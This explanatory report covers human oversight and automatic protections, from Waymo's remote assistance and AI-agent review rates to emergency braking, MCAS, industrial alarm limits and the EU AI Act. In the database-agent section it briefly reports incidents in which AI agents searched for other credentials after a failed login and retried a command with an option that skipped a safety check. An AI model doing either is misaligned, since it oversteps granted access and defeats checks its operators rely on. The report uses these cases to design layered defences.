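Delays can still be dangerous when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and slowed responses.

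The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually moved on without anyone fetching it. But one stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold.

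Such a queue can form quickly. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, and 70 assistants had handled no other requests and taken 20 seconds for each one, the last car would have waited four minutes. It might then have needed help again at the next junction.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But the software had also created much of the load. Waymo explained in its letter that its cars may send requests for advice even when they could confidently proceed. Many requests therefore resemble the alarms that nurses don't need to act on. At a hearing in March 2026, the company told city officials that it had adjusted the driving system and begun ranking problems by priority, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo would not say how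 long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

Making cars request help less often has the same drawback as silencing alarms, because a car may then not request help when it should. Another solution is to balance the number of cars and assistants. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or makes fewer cars available to passengers.

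Response times alone are a poor measure of how much protection remote assistants provide, because a fast answer can be wrong. Markey's office describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it.

### How much review an AI agent needs

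An organisation that uses AI agents can ask what share of their work people must check to reach a given reliability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated how confident it was. "Review" meant sending the finished answers with the lowest confidence to a person. Nobody actually reviewed them. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of them right, and calculated

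*reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers*

Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5% of questions and GPT-5.4 on 72.8%. To reach 76% accuracy, people would have to review 29.6% of Sonnet's answers but 39.2% of GPT's, because Sonnet's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Neither is among the strongest models any more, and newer ones may need less review.

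For Sonnet, the formula gives 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%. This is well above the target because the researchers chose the threshold with a five-point margin and then required 95% confidence that reliability on new cases was at least 76%. GLM-5.2 needed people to review only 10.9% of its answers and scored 76.2%, but it failed this stricter test. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, which sorted its answers so poorly that people would have had to review all of them.

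Higher accuracy targets quickly reduce the amount of review work saved. At a target of 85%, people would have to review more than 90% of every system's answers. Targets above 90% were impossible because the reviewers were right only 90% of the time.

People caught few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so an organisation should measure its reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming it. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that reviewers would have to be 67.7% accurate for Sonnet to meet the 76% target, and 80.5% accurate for GPT-5.4 to meet it. Such accuracy may be difficult to reach, since reviewers would mostly see the cases that the agent found hard.

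### Failures that leave no record

Operating records are most useful for staffing when they show the busiest hours and the longest waits, which an average can hide. If 99% of requests take five seconds and 1% take ten minutes, the average is 11 seconds, which a company could truthfully describe as a matter of seconds. A regulator would learn more from the share of requests that took longer than, say, two minutes, and from what the cars did while they waited. SFMTA has asked California's regulators to make the number, length and location of stoppages public.

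Records also tend to get worse when the load is heaviest. On the day of the blackout, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, while Waymo had 1,593 stoppages. Many of those stoppages may have bothered nobody, but SFMTA says its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

Failures that nobody notices seldom appear in the records. A car that misreads a junction with high confidence sends no request for help, and a patient can deteriorate without crossing any of the monitor's limits. Breast screening is an exception because a missed cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it, so researchers can go back and count the misses.

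Sometimes a log contains evidence of a failure, but nobody uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full logs of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of the runs, the model found that evidence contradicting the agent's mistake had appeared before the run ended. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases. These percentages are uncertain because no person checked the model's judgements. The researchers also knew in advance that every run had failed, whereas a company reading its own logs would not know which runs had failed.

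Judging by the hospital-record test, Sonnet would answer 704 of 1,000 questions confidently enough to avoid review, and about 114 of those answers would be wrong. The company's records would list the wrong answers as completed work, so the errors could go unseen. The company could estimate how many there are by having someone carefully check a random sample of 100 accepted answers, which should turn up about 16 errors.

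## The record of protections that act without anyone's attention

An error that no reviewer sees may do little damage if something else blocks it, stops it in time or makes it reversible. Automatic protections can do this while the supervisor is asleep, but the parts they depend on can also fail without anyone noticing.

### What still has to work when nobody is watching

A hard limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of danger. But a machine guard's interlock protects people only if its switch works and nobody has taped it shut. Heavy lorries in the European Union have a speed limiter that stops the engine from pushing them past 90 km/h, though they can still roll faster downhill. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, but it doesn't protect anything inside it, so whoever sets it up has to keep passwords and valuable data out.

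Hard limits also block useful actions. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

A protection that acts only when it detects a hazard interferes less with normal operation than one that is always active, but it depends on more things working. Emergency braking, for example, needs a clean sensor, software that recognises the obstacle, working brakes and a road with enough grip, and it has to act within a few seconds.

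Measures that reduce harm act after something has gone wrong. A backup has to be recent and out of reach of whatever destroyed the original, and someone should have checked that it can be restored. A delay before an irreversible step, such as a 30-day wait before a service erases a closed account, gives people time to object but achieves nothing if nobody looks. Similarly, if a company sends an update to 1% of its customers first and to everyone else a day later by default, a fault that nobody noticed will reach all of them. Delays and staged releases work without a supervisor only if the next step waits for an approval or a passed test.

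### Emergency braking and rear-end crashes

Automatic emergency braking estimates the distance and closing speed to the vehicle ahead. Most systems warn the driver first and brake if the driver doesn't. The evidence on these systems is unusually good because millions of cars have them and police record many of the crashes.

The best-known estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 US states to compare cars that had an optional system with cars of the same model without it, adjusting for other influences on crash risk. Two Volvo models came standard with a low-speed system that worked up to 19 mph and gave no warning, so the study compared them with similar cars from other makers.

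| Change in crash rate | Warning only | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Being hit from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

A warning helps only if the driver responds, so the gap between 27% and 50% suggests how much automatic braking adds. People who pay for safety features may drive more carefully, but that applies to buyers of the warning too. The advantage of braking doesn't appear everywhere, however. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) reports that large trucks with a warning system had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds, while those with automatic braking had only 12% fewer.

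PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety agency, has since analysed far more crashes. For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), researchers linked the factory equipment of 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. To allow for differences in how much the cars were on the road, they counted how often other vehicles hit them from behind. Before adjustments for such things as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit, the calculation is

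*reduction = 1 − (times hitting ÷ times hit, with braking) ÷ (times hitting ÷ times hit, without braking)*

PARTS found that cars with automatic braking hit other vehicles 49.1% less often, relative to how often they were hit themselves, than cars without it (95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 49.7%). For example, if cars without automatic braking hit other vehicles 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are hit, cars with it would hit other vehicles about 510 times for every 1,000 times they are hit.

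The method assumes that automatic braking doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind. The last row of the table gives some reason to doubt this. A car that brakes suddenly may surprise the driver behind it. If automatic braking makes a car 20% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction in the example is about 39%. But studies that measured exposure in other ways got nearly the same result as PARTS. The 2017 study found a 50% reduction per insured year, and a later IIHS study found a 49% reduction per mile for one model on motorways. An estimate of about half therefore looks sound.

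This result corresponds to the last term in the formula for the chemical plant, the chance that the protection fails when the person has already missed the danger. Roughly half of the drivers who would have crashed without the system still crash with it. That is far worse than the imagined trip switch, which failed one time in a hundred, and some of the crashes were avoided because drivers responded to the warning. The system is still very valuable, because halving a common type of crash prevents a great deal of harm.

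PARTS found a larger reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries (55.3%), but a smaller one in crashes with fatal or serious injuries (41.8%). Speed may explain the smaller figure, since a fast car has less time to stop after it detects an obstacle. The early systems were designed mainly for one car following another in a line at low speed on a dry road, according to IIHS's *Autobrake is good, but it could be better* (2019). IIHS's own test, run at 12 and 25 mph, encouraged this design. IIHS later found that only 3% of police-reported rear-end crashes happen on roads with such low speed limits.

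Newer automatic emergency braking systems do better than older ones. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that the systems reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles tested did well on a tougher test at higher speeds.

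Detectors are much less effective where the danger is harder to recognise. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5% in the PARTS data. A warning alone made no significant difference to crashes in which a car left the road, but adding a system that steers the car back reduced them by 5.3%.

### Partial driving automation in the same cars

Emergency braking acts only in an emergency and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver. Partial driving automation does most of the steering and speed control while the driver supervises. It might prevent crashes by keeping a steady distance from the car ahead and staying in the lane, or cause them by letting the driver's attention drift.

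*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) looked for an effect of partial automation beyond that of the crash-avoidance systems in the same cars. It compared crashes per mile in 17 states for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW vehicles from 2013 to 2017. The study included only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, where partial automation should help most, and adjusted for the state, the model year and the driver's age and sex.

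Nissan's partial automation seemed to work at first, because Rogues with it had fewer crashes than Rogues with only automatic braking or lane-departure prevention. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation.

| Rogues with partial automation, compared with those that had only crash avoidance | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
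|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The difference was larger where the system was mostly off, so something else about the cars or their owners probably caused much of it. Headlights may be part of the reason, because the difference in lane-departure crashes on motorways was largest in the dark. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and better headlights reduce night-time single-vehicle crashes by about 15% (IIHS, 2024).

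BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane-departure prevention alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino did not compare rear-end crashes among the BMWs because those with partial automation also had better emergency braking.

The study found no convincing evidence of a benefit from the automation, but it couldn't rule one out. Nobody knew whether the automation was on during a crash. In one field test that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers had it on for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average. If it prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, and was on for 20% of miles, total crashes would fall by only 6%, too little for this study to detect. The systems were also early designs. Still, emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49% in the same Rogues on the same kind of road, an effect easily large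 enough for the study to detect.

Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, drew the same contrast in March 2026 at a meeting on two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, she said the institute had demonstrated that partial automation did not lower crash rates, a claim a little stronger than the evidence supports. Cicchino recommends treating partial automation as a convenience and keeping emergency braking on while using it.

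### Trains that stop when the driver does not

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and entered a single track where a freight train was coming the other way. The driver had been texting and sent his last message 22 seconds before the collision. He never braked, and 25 people died. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented the collision. About a month later, Congress required the system on most main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals.

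A computer on the train tracks its position and speed and receives the signals and speed limits ahead. It calculates the distance the train needs to stop, warns the driver when the train gets close to the point where it must start braking, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. At Chatsworth it would have started braking before the red signal. To work without the driver, it needs a correct position, an accurate map of the track, a radio link and good brakes.

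The original deadline for installing positive train control was the end of 2015, but railways did not finish until late 2020. In December 2017, on a line where the system was not yet in operation, an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at nearly 80 mph, and three passengers died.

The collisions that train control is meant to prevent are so rare that a few years without one prove little. Unlike the evidence for emergency braking, the evidence for train control therefore comes mainly from reconstructing past accidents and asking whether the system would have stopped the train. The case is convincing for Chatsworth, because the system would have needed to detect only that the signal was red. It is much harder to prevent a collision with a car stuck on a level crossing, which the system generally cannot detect.

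### Jets that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, which makes a warning useless. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up. It needs no action from the pilot, who can still override it, according to Defence Blog. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out in an F-16 and survived because of the system.

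The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. These numbers are more convincing than most counts of near misses, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died. They don't include crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't show how often it fails.

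The laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The US Navy is about to install it on some of its jets, according to Aviation Week, and Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, according to *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026).

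The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. According to Air Combat Command, the rule was that the system should activate only when it has to. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and if the system kept interrupting them, they would have good reason to turn it off.

### False activations, off switches and reliance

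Like a human supervisor, an automatic protection can miss a real danger or act when there is none, and rare dangers are difficult for both. A braking system that assesses the road ten times a second, with one false alarm per ten million assessments, would brake unnecessarily about once every 280 hours, or once every nine months for someone who drives an hour a day. Without better sensors, engineers can make this rarer only by requiring more evidence before the car brakes, so it brakes later and misses more real obstacles.

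Anthropic faced this choice with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecks the blocked actions and cuts this to 0.4%, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. After a false block, the agent can usually just try again by a safer route, so the designers can accept more false alarms than a carmaker can, since a false alarm in a car may mean needless braking on a motorway.

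People switch off protections that annoy them. Cicchino cites a study in which only about half of drivers kept lane-departure prevention on, even in cars that remembered the setting. Nissan's version came on only if the driver selected it on every trip. But IIHS reports that most drivers who use crash-avoidance features leave them on all the time, because the features do nothing in normal driving. Companies also disable protections or leave them out. Uber had turned off a Volvo's own emergency braking while its experimental system was driving, and that system was driving when the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The maker of the Therac-25 radiation machine left out the hardware interlocks of earlier models and relied on software, and patients received massive overdoses.

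People may also take more risks because they feel protected. In a study of a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers rated the drivers with anti-lock brakes as less careful. Emergency braking does not seem to have had this effect to the same degree, perhaps because drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working on any wet road, whereas emergency braking rarely does anything they would notice. The crash studies count crashes, so their results already include the effect of any extra carelessness, and it wasn't enough to cancel the benefit.

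Relying on a protection is still dangerous when the protection is missing, as it was for the relaxed operator in the chemical plant. For example, a driver who is used to emergency braking may borrow a car without it.

### The 737 MAX

A protection can also cause an accident. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the aeroplane was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aeroplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

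MCAS, an automatic protection on the Boeing 737 MAX, acted on a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. It repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and the software could act again after the pilots had corrected it. If MCAS failed, Boeing relied on the pilots to recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, though the manuals given to airlines did not explain the system. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

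The remedies were well known, and Boeing's redesign used several of them. MCAS now compares both sensors and stops acting if they disagree by more than a few degrees. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which is wrong, so this works only because the aeroplane can fly safely without MCAS. If a protection must keep working after a sensor fails, designers can use three sensors and trust the two that agree, but ice could still block all three at once.

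MCAS also has less authority now. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the controls. A protection with such limited authority can do little harm, but it may also be unable to deal with a severe emergency. Emergency braking needs full force to be useful, so its designers depend more on avoiding false activations.

An override works only if someone recognises the fault and can still act. The Ethiopian pilots used the switches that cut power to the tail surface, but by then the aeroplane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the surface back by hand. Designers should therefore test an override in the conditions where someone would need it, including high speed, loud alarms and a crew who don't yet know what is wrong.

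Regular testing deals with protections that have quietly stopped working. If a trip switch fails at a constant rate and only a test reveals the fault, the share of time it is out of action is approximately

*failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2*

A switch that fails on average once in ten years and is tested once a year is out of action about 5% of the time, because each fault lasts an average of half a year before a test finds it. Monthly tests cut this to about 0.4%. Testing can also introduce faults, for example if a technician forgets to reconnect the switch.

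Some protections can check themselves for faults. The US rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires cars to detect faults in emergency braking, including blocked sensors, and warn the driver. The driver still has to arrange the repair. The rule also includes two tests for false activation. It is due to apply to cars made from September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that its future is uncertain.

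### An AI agent with access to a production database

In one case in Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database when the user had not intended this. An example with invented details shows how the different protections could work together. An online shop asks an agent to merge 4,000 pairs of customer records that look like duplicates, in a database that also holds orders and card details.

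The first step is to restrict the agent's database account so that it can read and change customer records but can't read card details or delete a table. The database enforces these limits even if the agent misunderstands the task, which makes them much stronger than an instruction not to delete anything. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent whose login failed began to search for other credentials. In another, an agent whose command failed a safety check tried again with an option that skipped the check. The shop should therefore run the agent in a sandbox that contains no other passwords and can connect only to the database.

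The next protections are detectors. The agent makes its changes in *transactions*, groups of changes that a database either applies completely or discards. Before each transaction takes effect, a separate program counts the affected records and discards the transaction if there are more than 200. A classifier also compares each command with the user's request. The agent stops after several blocked commands. Claude Code similarly ends the process after repeated blocks in sessions that have no screen for asking a person.

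Finally, the shop limits the damage from whatever gets through. The agent hides the old records instead of erasing them, and the shop keeps them for 30 days. The agent merges 40 pairs first, then waits for approval to continue. Backups belong to a different account so that one mistake by the agent can't delete both the database and its backups.

Backups also need to be frequent. If the last one ran at 2 a.m. and the agent destroys the orders at 5 p.m., the shop loses 15 hours of orders, or 3,000 at a rate of 200 an hour. Copying the database's log of changes every five minutes would reduce the loss to about 17 orders.

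| Possible harm | Main protection | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the customer table | Its account has no permission to delete tables | When to lift the limit for a planned change |
| The agent leaks card details | Its account cannot read them, and the sandbox blocks outside connections | Which data the agent needs |
| One faulty command changes every record | The record counter discards it, and a backup can restore the data | Whether an unusually large change is intended |
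| The agent merges two different people | The shop can restore the old records for 30 days | Whether the two records belong to the same person |
| The agent correctly carries out a bad request | None | Whether the shop should make the change at all |

The error in the fourth row is the most likely to cause trouble. A father and son with the same name and address look like duplicates. Merging them is within the agent's permissions, affects only two records and matches what the user asked for, so neither the limits nor the detectors would stop it. The shop can undo the merge only if someone discovers it within 30 days. The backups won't help either if the shop deletes them after a month.

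This is a better job for a person than approving every command. The reviewer has days to examine a few merges with the order histories side by side. Even so, checking the first 40 pairs and finding no mistakes would show only that the error rate is probably below about 7%, so nearly 300 of the 4,000 merges could still be wrong. If the reviewer also checks a random 300 of the finished merges and finds no mistakes, the likely maximum falls to about 40. The shop then has to decide whether to accept that many or have someone check every pair in which the two first orders came from different email addresses.

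## What safety standards and laws require of the human and the machine

The online shop in that example can decide how far to rely on a reviewer. Chemical plants, nuclear power stations and carmakers work under standards and laws that partly determine this. These rules reflect assumptions an industry has made about people, often after an accident. Some assumptions rest on measurements, but committees of engineers chose many of the numbers by judgement.

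### Credit for an operator's response

Chemical companies estimate accident rates with *layer-of-protection analysis*. The analyst multiplies the frequency of a failure by each safeguard's chance of failing to stop it, as in the formula for the imagined plant, but uses round numbers, mostly powers of ten. The company adds another safeguard if the result is higher than it will tolerate. The international standard IEC 61511 covers the automatic shutdown systems that companies often add. Many analysts take their numbers from guidance by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body.

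An operator's response to an alarm counts as a separate layer of protection only if the alarm clearly indicates the problem and the operator has a written procedure and training in it. Neither the alarm nor the operator's controls may depend on the part that failed, or on another safeguard the analyst has already counted. The company must also be able to show, through records and drills, that the arrangement still works.

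For a response that meets these conditions, the analyst usually assumes that the operator fails one time in ten, which lowers the estimated risk by a factor of ten. IEC 61511 allows at most a factor of ten for any protection layer that runs on the plant's ordinary control system, as most alarms do. The Center's 2015 guidance allows a factor of 100 in one unusual case, when several instruments reveal the problem and the operator has more than 24 hours to deal with it.

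The operator also needs enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the cause and act, and the process needs time to respond. Many companies require at least 10 minutes for an action in the control room, and 20 or 30 if someone has to walk to a valve. If there is less time, they give the operator no credit as a safeguard.

The one-in-ten figure matches one in a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. Their standard curve puts the chance that a control-room crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event at 10% after 10 minutes, 1% after 20 and 0.1% after 30. These numbers came largely from expert judgement, and nobody derived the one-in-ten figure by counting missed alarms across the industry. About half of the people in a laboratory missed a single automation failure, a much higher rate than one in ten, but they had no alarm. Without one, the analyst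 would normally give the operator no credit.

Suppose the cooling pump in the imagined plant stops once every ten years and, each time, the reactor will burst unless something prevents it. A relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The company will tolerate one burst in 100,000 years.

| Safeguards | Bursts per year | Average time between bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1,000 years |
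| Relief valve and operator | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Relief valve and automatic shutdown | 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| All three | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001 | 1,000,000 years |

With the operator but no automatic shutdown, the plant misses its safety target by a factor of ten. A shutdown system that fails one time in a hundred meets the target without the operator. If the operator's alarm uses the same sensor as the shutdown, the analyst can't count both as separate protections, and the estimate goes back to one accident every 100,000 years.

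The shutdown also protects the company if it has overestimated how reliably its staff catch alarms. If the operator misses half of them, the plant without a shutdown would average one burst every 2,000 years instead of every 10,000. With all three safeguards, it would average one every 200,000 years, still twice the target interval.

### The first half-hour of a nuclear accident

Nuclear designers allow people more time. Germany and several other countries apply the *30-minute rule*, which requires that automatic systems be able to keep the reactor safe for the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action. According to Swain and Guttmann's curve, the chance that a crew fails to diagnose the problem is a hundred times lower with 30 minutes than with 10.

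The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 applies a similar idea to individual actions. It allots time for diagnosis, with more for rarer and more serious accidents, then adds time for operators to work the controls. If diagnosis gets 20 minutes and the action another 5, a pump that has to start within 15 minutes must start automatically, but an operator can start one that isn't needed for an hour.

Engineers first chose such intervals by judgement. In the early 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for simulator exercises to check them and had researchers compare the results with events at real plants. That is better evidence than most industries have, although a crew in a simulator expects an accident. Some newer designs rely on people even less. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to need no operator action for 72 hours after an accident.

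The rule limits what the design may require of operators, but it doesn't stop them from acting early, and an automatic protection can still fail if they misunderstand the situation and turn it down. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but within minutes the operators cut back the flow because a gauge reading led them to think there was too much water. The reactor was actually losing water, and part of its core melted.

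### Limits on the number of alarms

An operator who can handle one alarm in ten minutes may be unable to handle fifty at once. In 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. Britain's safety regulator then commissioned a survey of control rooms, which contributed to EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems from an association of industrial companies.

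*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) interprets the guide as allowing six high-priority alarms an hour, or ten minutes for each. The international standard IEC 62682 gives similar benchmarks for all alarms one operator receives. It treats about six an hour as acceptable, about twelve an hour as the most an operator can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood.

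The benchmarks come mainly from surveys and experience, so they are better as a warning sign than as a measure of how many alarms operators miss. An average can also hide a flood of alarms. An operator who receives none for seven hours and 48 in the eighth still averages six an hour, which is the acceptable industrial rate. The intensive care unit with 41 alarms per bed per hour gave a nurse with a single patient almost seven times that rate. Hospital alarms are often quicker to check, but probably not by enough to offset the difference.

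Companies do not always keep to published limits. Johnsen and Park report that when Norway's petroleum regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, it criticized all but one installation. An earlier review of 30% of North Sea control rooms found persistent problems with alarms and poor support for operators in emergencies.

Johnsen and Park also doubt that people can decide well in less than two minutes. They base this partly on US Airways Flight 1549, whose experienced pilots took about that long to decide what to do after birds disabled both engines in 2009. One crew's success can't establish a minimum for everyone, and Johnsen and Park accept that driving is more structured. But drivers on a motorway have only a few seconds, which is so much less than two minutes that carmakers have to plan for drivers who don't respond in time.

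### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. According to the British government's Vehicle Certification Agency, the system is in primary control during that time. The original regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments later raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 2022). The amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, has been in force since January 2023.

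When the car approaches the limits of what it can handle, it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a *transition demand*. It also suspends anything the driver was watching on its built-in screens, as UNECE explains. The warning must escalate within four seconds. The car must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as eye movements and use of the controls.

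If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s², about half of what a car can achieve on a dry road. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

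At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds and another 35 while braking at 4 m/s², or roughly 200 metres in total. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 metres. De Winter and colleagues warned that sensors may not reliably detect an obstacle that far ahead. The regulation addresses this by making the car responsible for avoiding obstacles, so the ten seconds are mainly for events that don't need an immediate response, such as a motorway exit.

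Ten seconds is also generous compared with most takeover times researchers have measured in simulators. A driver who needs fifteen will find the car slowing down rather than out of control. The stopped car can still be a hazard to traffic behind it, and the driver gets no request if the system doesn't detect its own mistake. To reduce such mistakes, the regulation's guidance compares how the car handles vehicles that cut in with a model of an attentive human driver, who starts to brake a little over a second after perceiving the danger. Regulators don't test how reliably the car's owners take over.

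### The 2026 recommendations on partial automation

Partial driving automation systems depend much more on the driver's attention. A UN regulation published on EUR-Lex sets minimum safety requirements for them. In the United States, the NTSB found an overall lack of federal guidelines for these systems when it investigated two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode.

In April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines under which partial automation would operate together with emergency braking, speed assistance and driver monitoring. The guidelines would also set a maximum speed for each system based on its full capabilities. The NTSB asked Ford to make its BlueCruise system work only when emergency braking is on, and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set the cruise control.

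Under the driver-monitoring recommendations, the system should detect both single long glances away from the road and many short ones that add up over time. It should also detect when a driver who seems to be looking ahead is really looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen. But as the test-track crashes showed, a driver can look at an obstacle and still not brake.

That is the main reason for joining the safeguards together, though a list of equipment doesn't guarantee that any of it will work. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes a crash in Philadelphia in which neither the driver nor the car braked before hitting a stationary vehicle at 72 mph. Emergency braking may not recognise a stopped car in time at that speed, so a speed limit for the automation could matter as much as keeping emergency braking switched on.

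Two crash investigations can reveal a design weakness, but not how many deaths a remedy would prevent. The board therefore also wants new cars to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and whether any safety system had a fault. Cicchino's study of partial automation lacked this kind of information. The board can only recommend, so carmakers and regulators don't have to comply. In 2017 the board asked the department to define what data such cars should record, and it has now closed that request as "Unacceptable Action".

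### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring staff, grading students and assessing creditworthiness, and AI in products such as medical devices. The law divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

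Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is probably not enough, since clear instructions about the car's limits did not prevent the test-track crashes.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border control, migration and asylum. Checking separately should keep one person's mistake from influencing the other.

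The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

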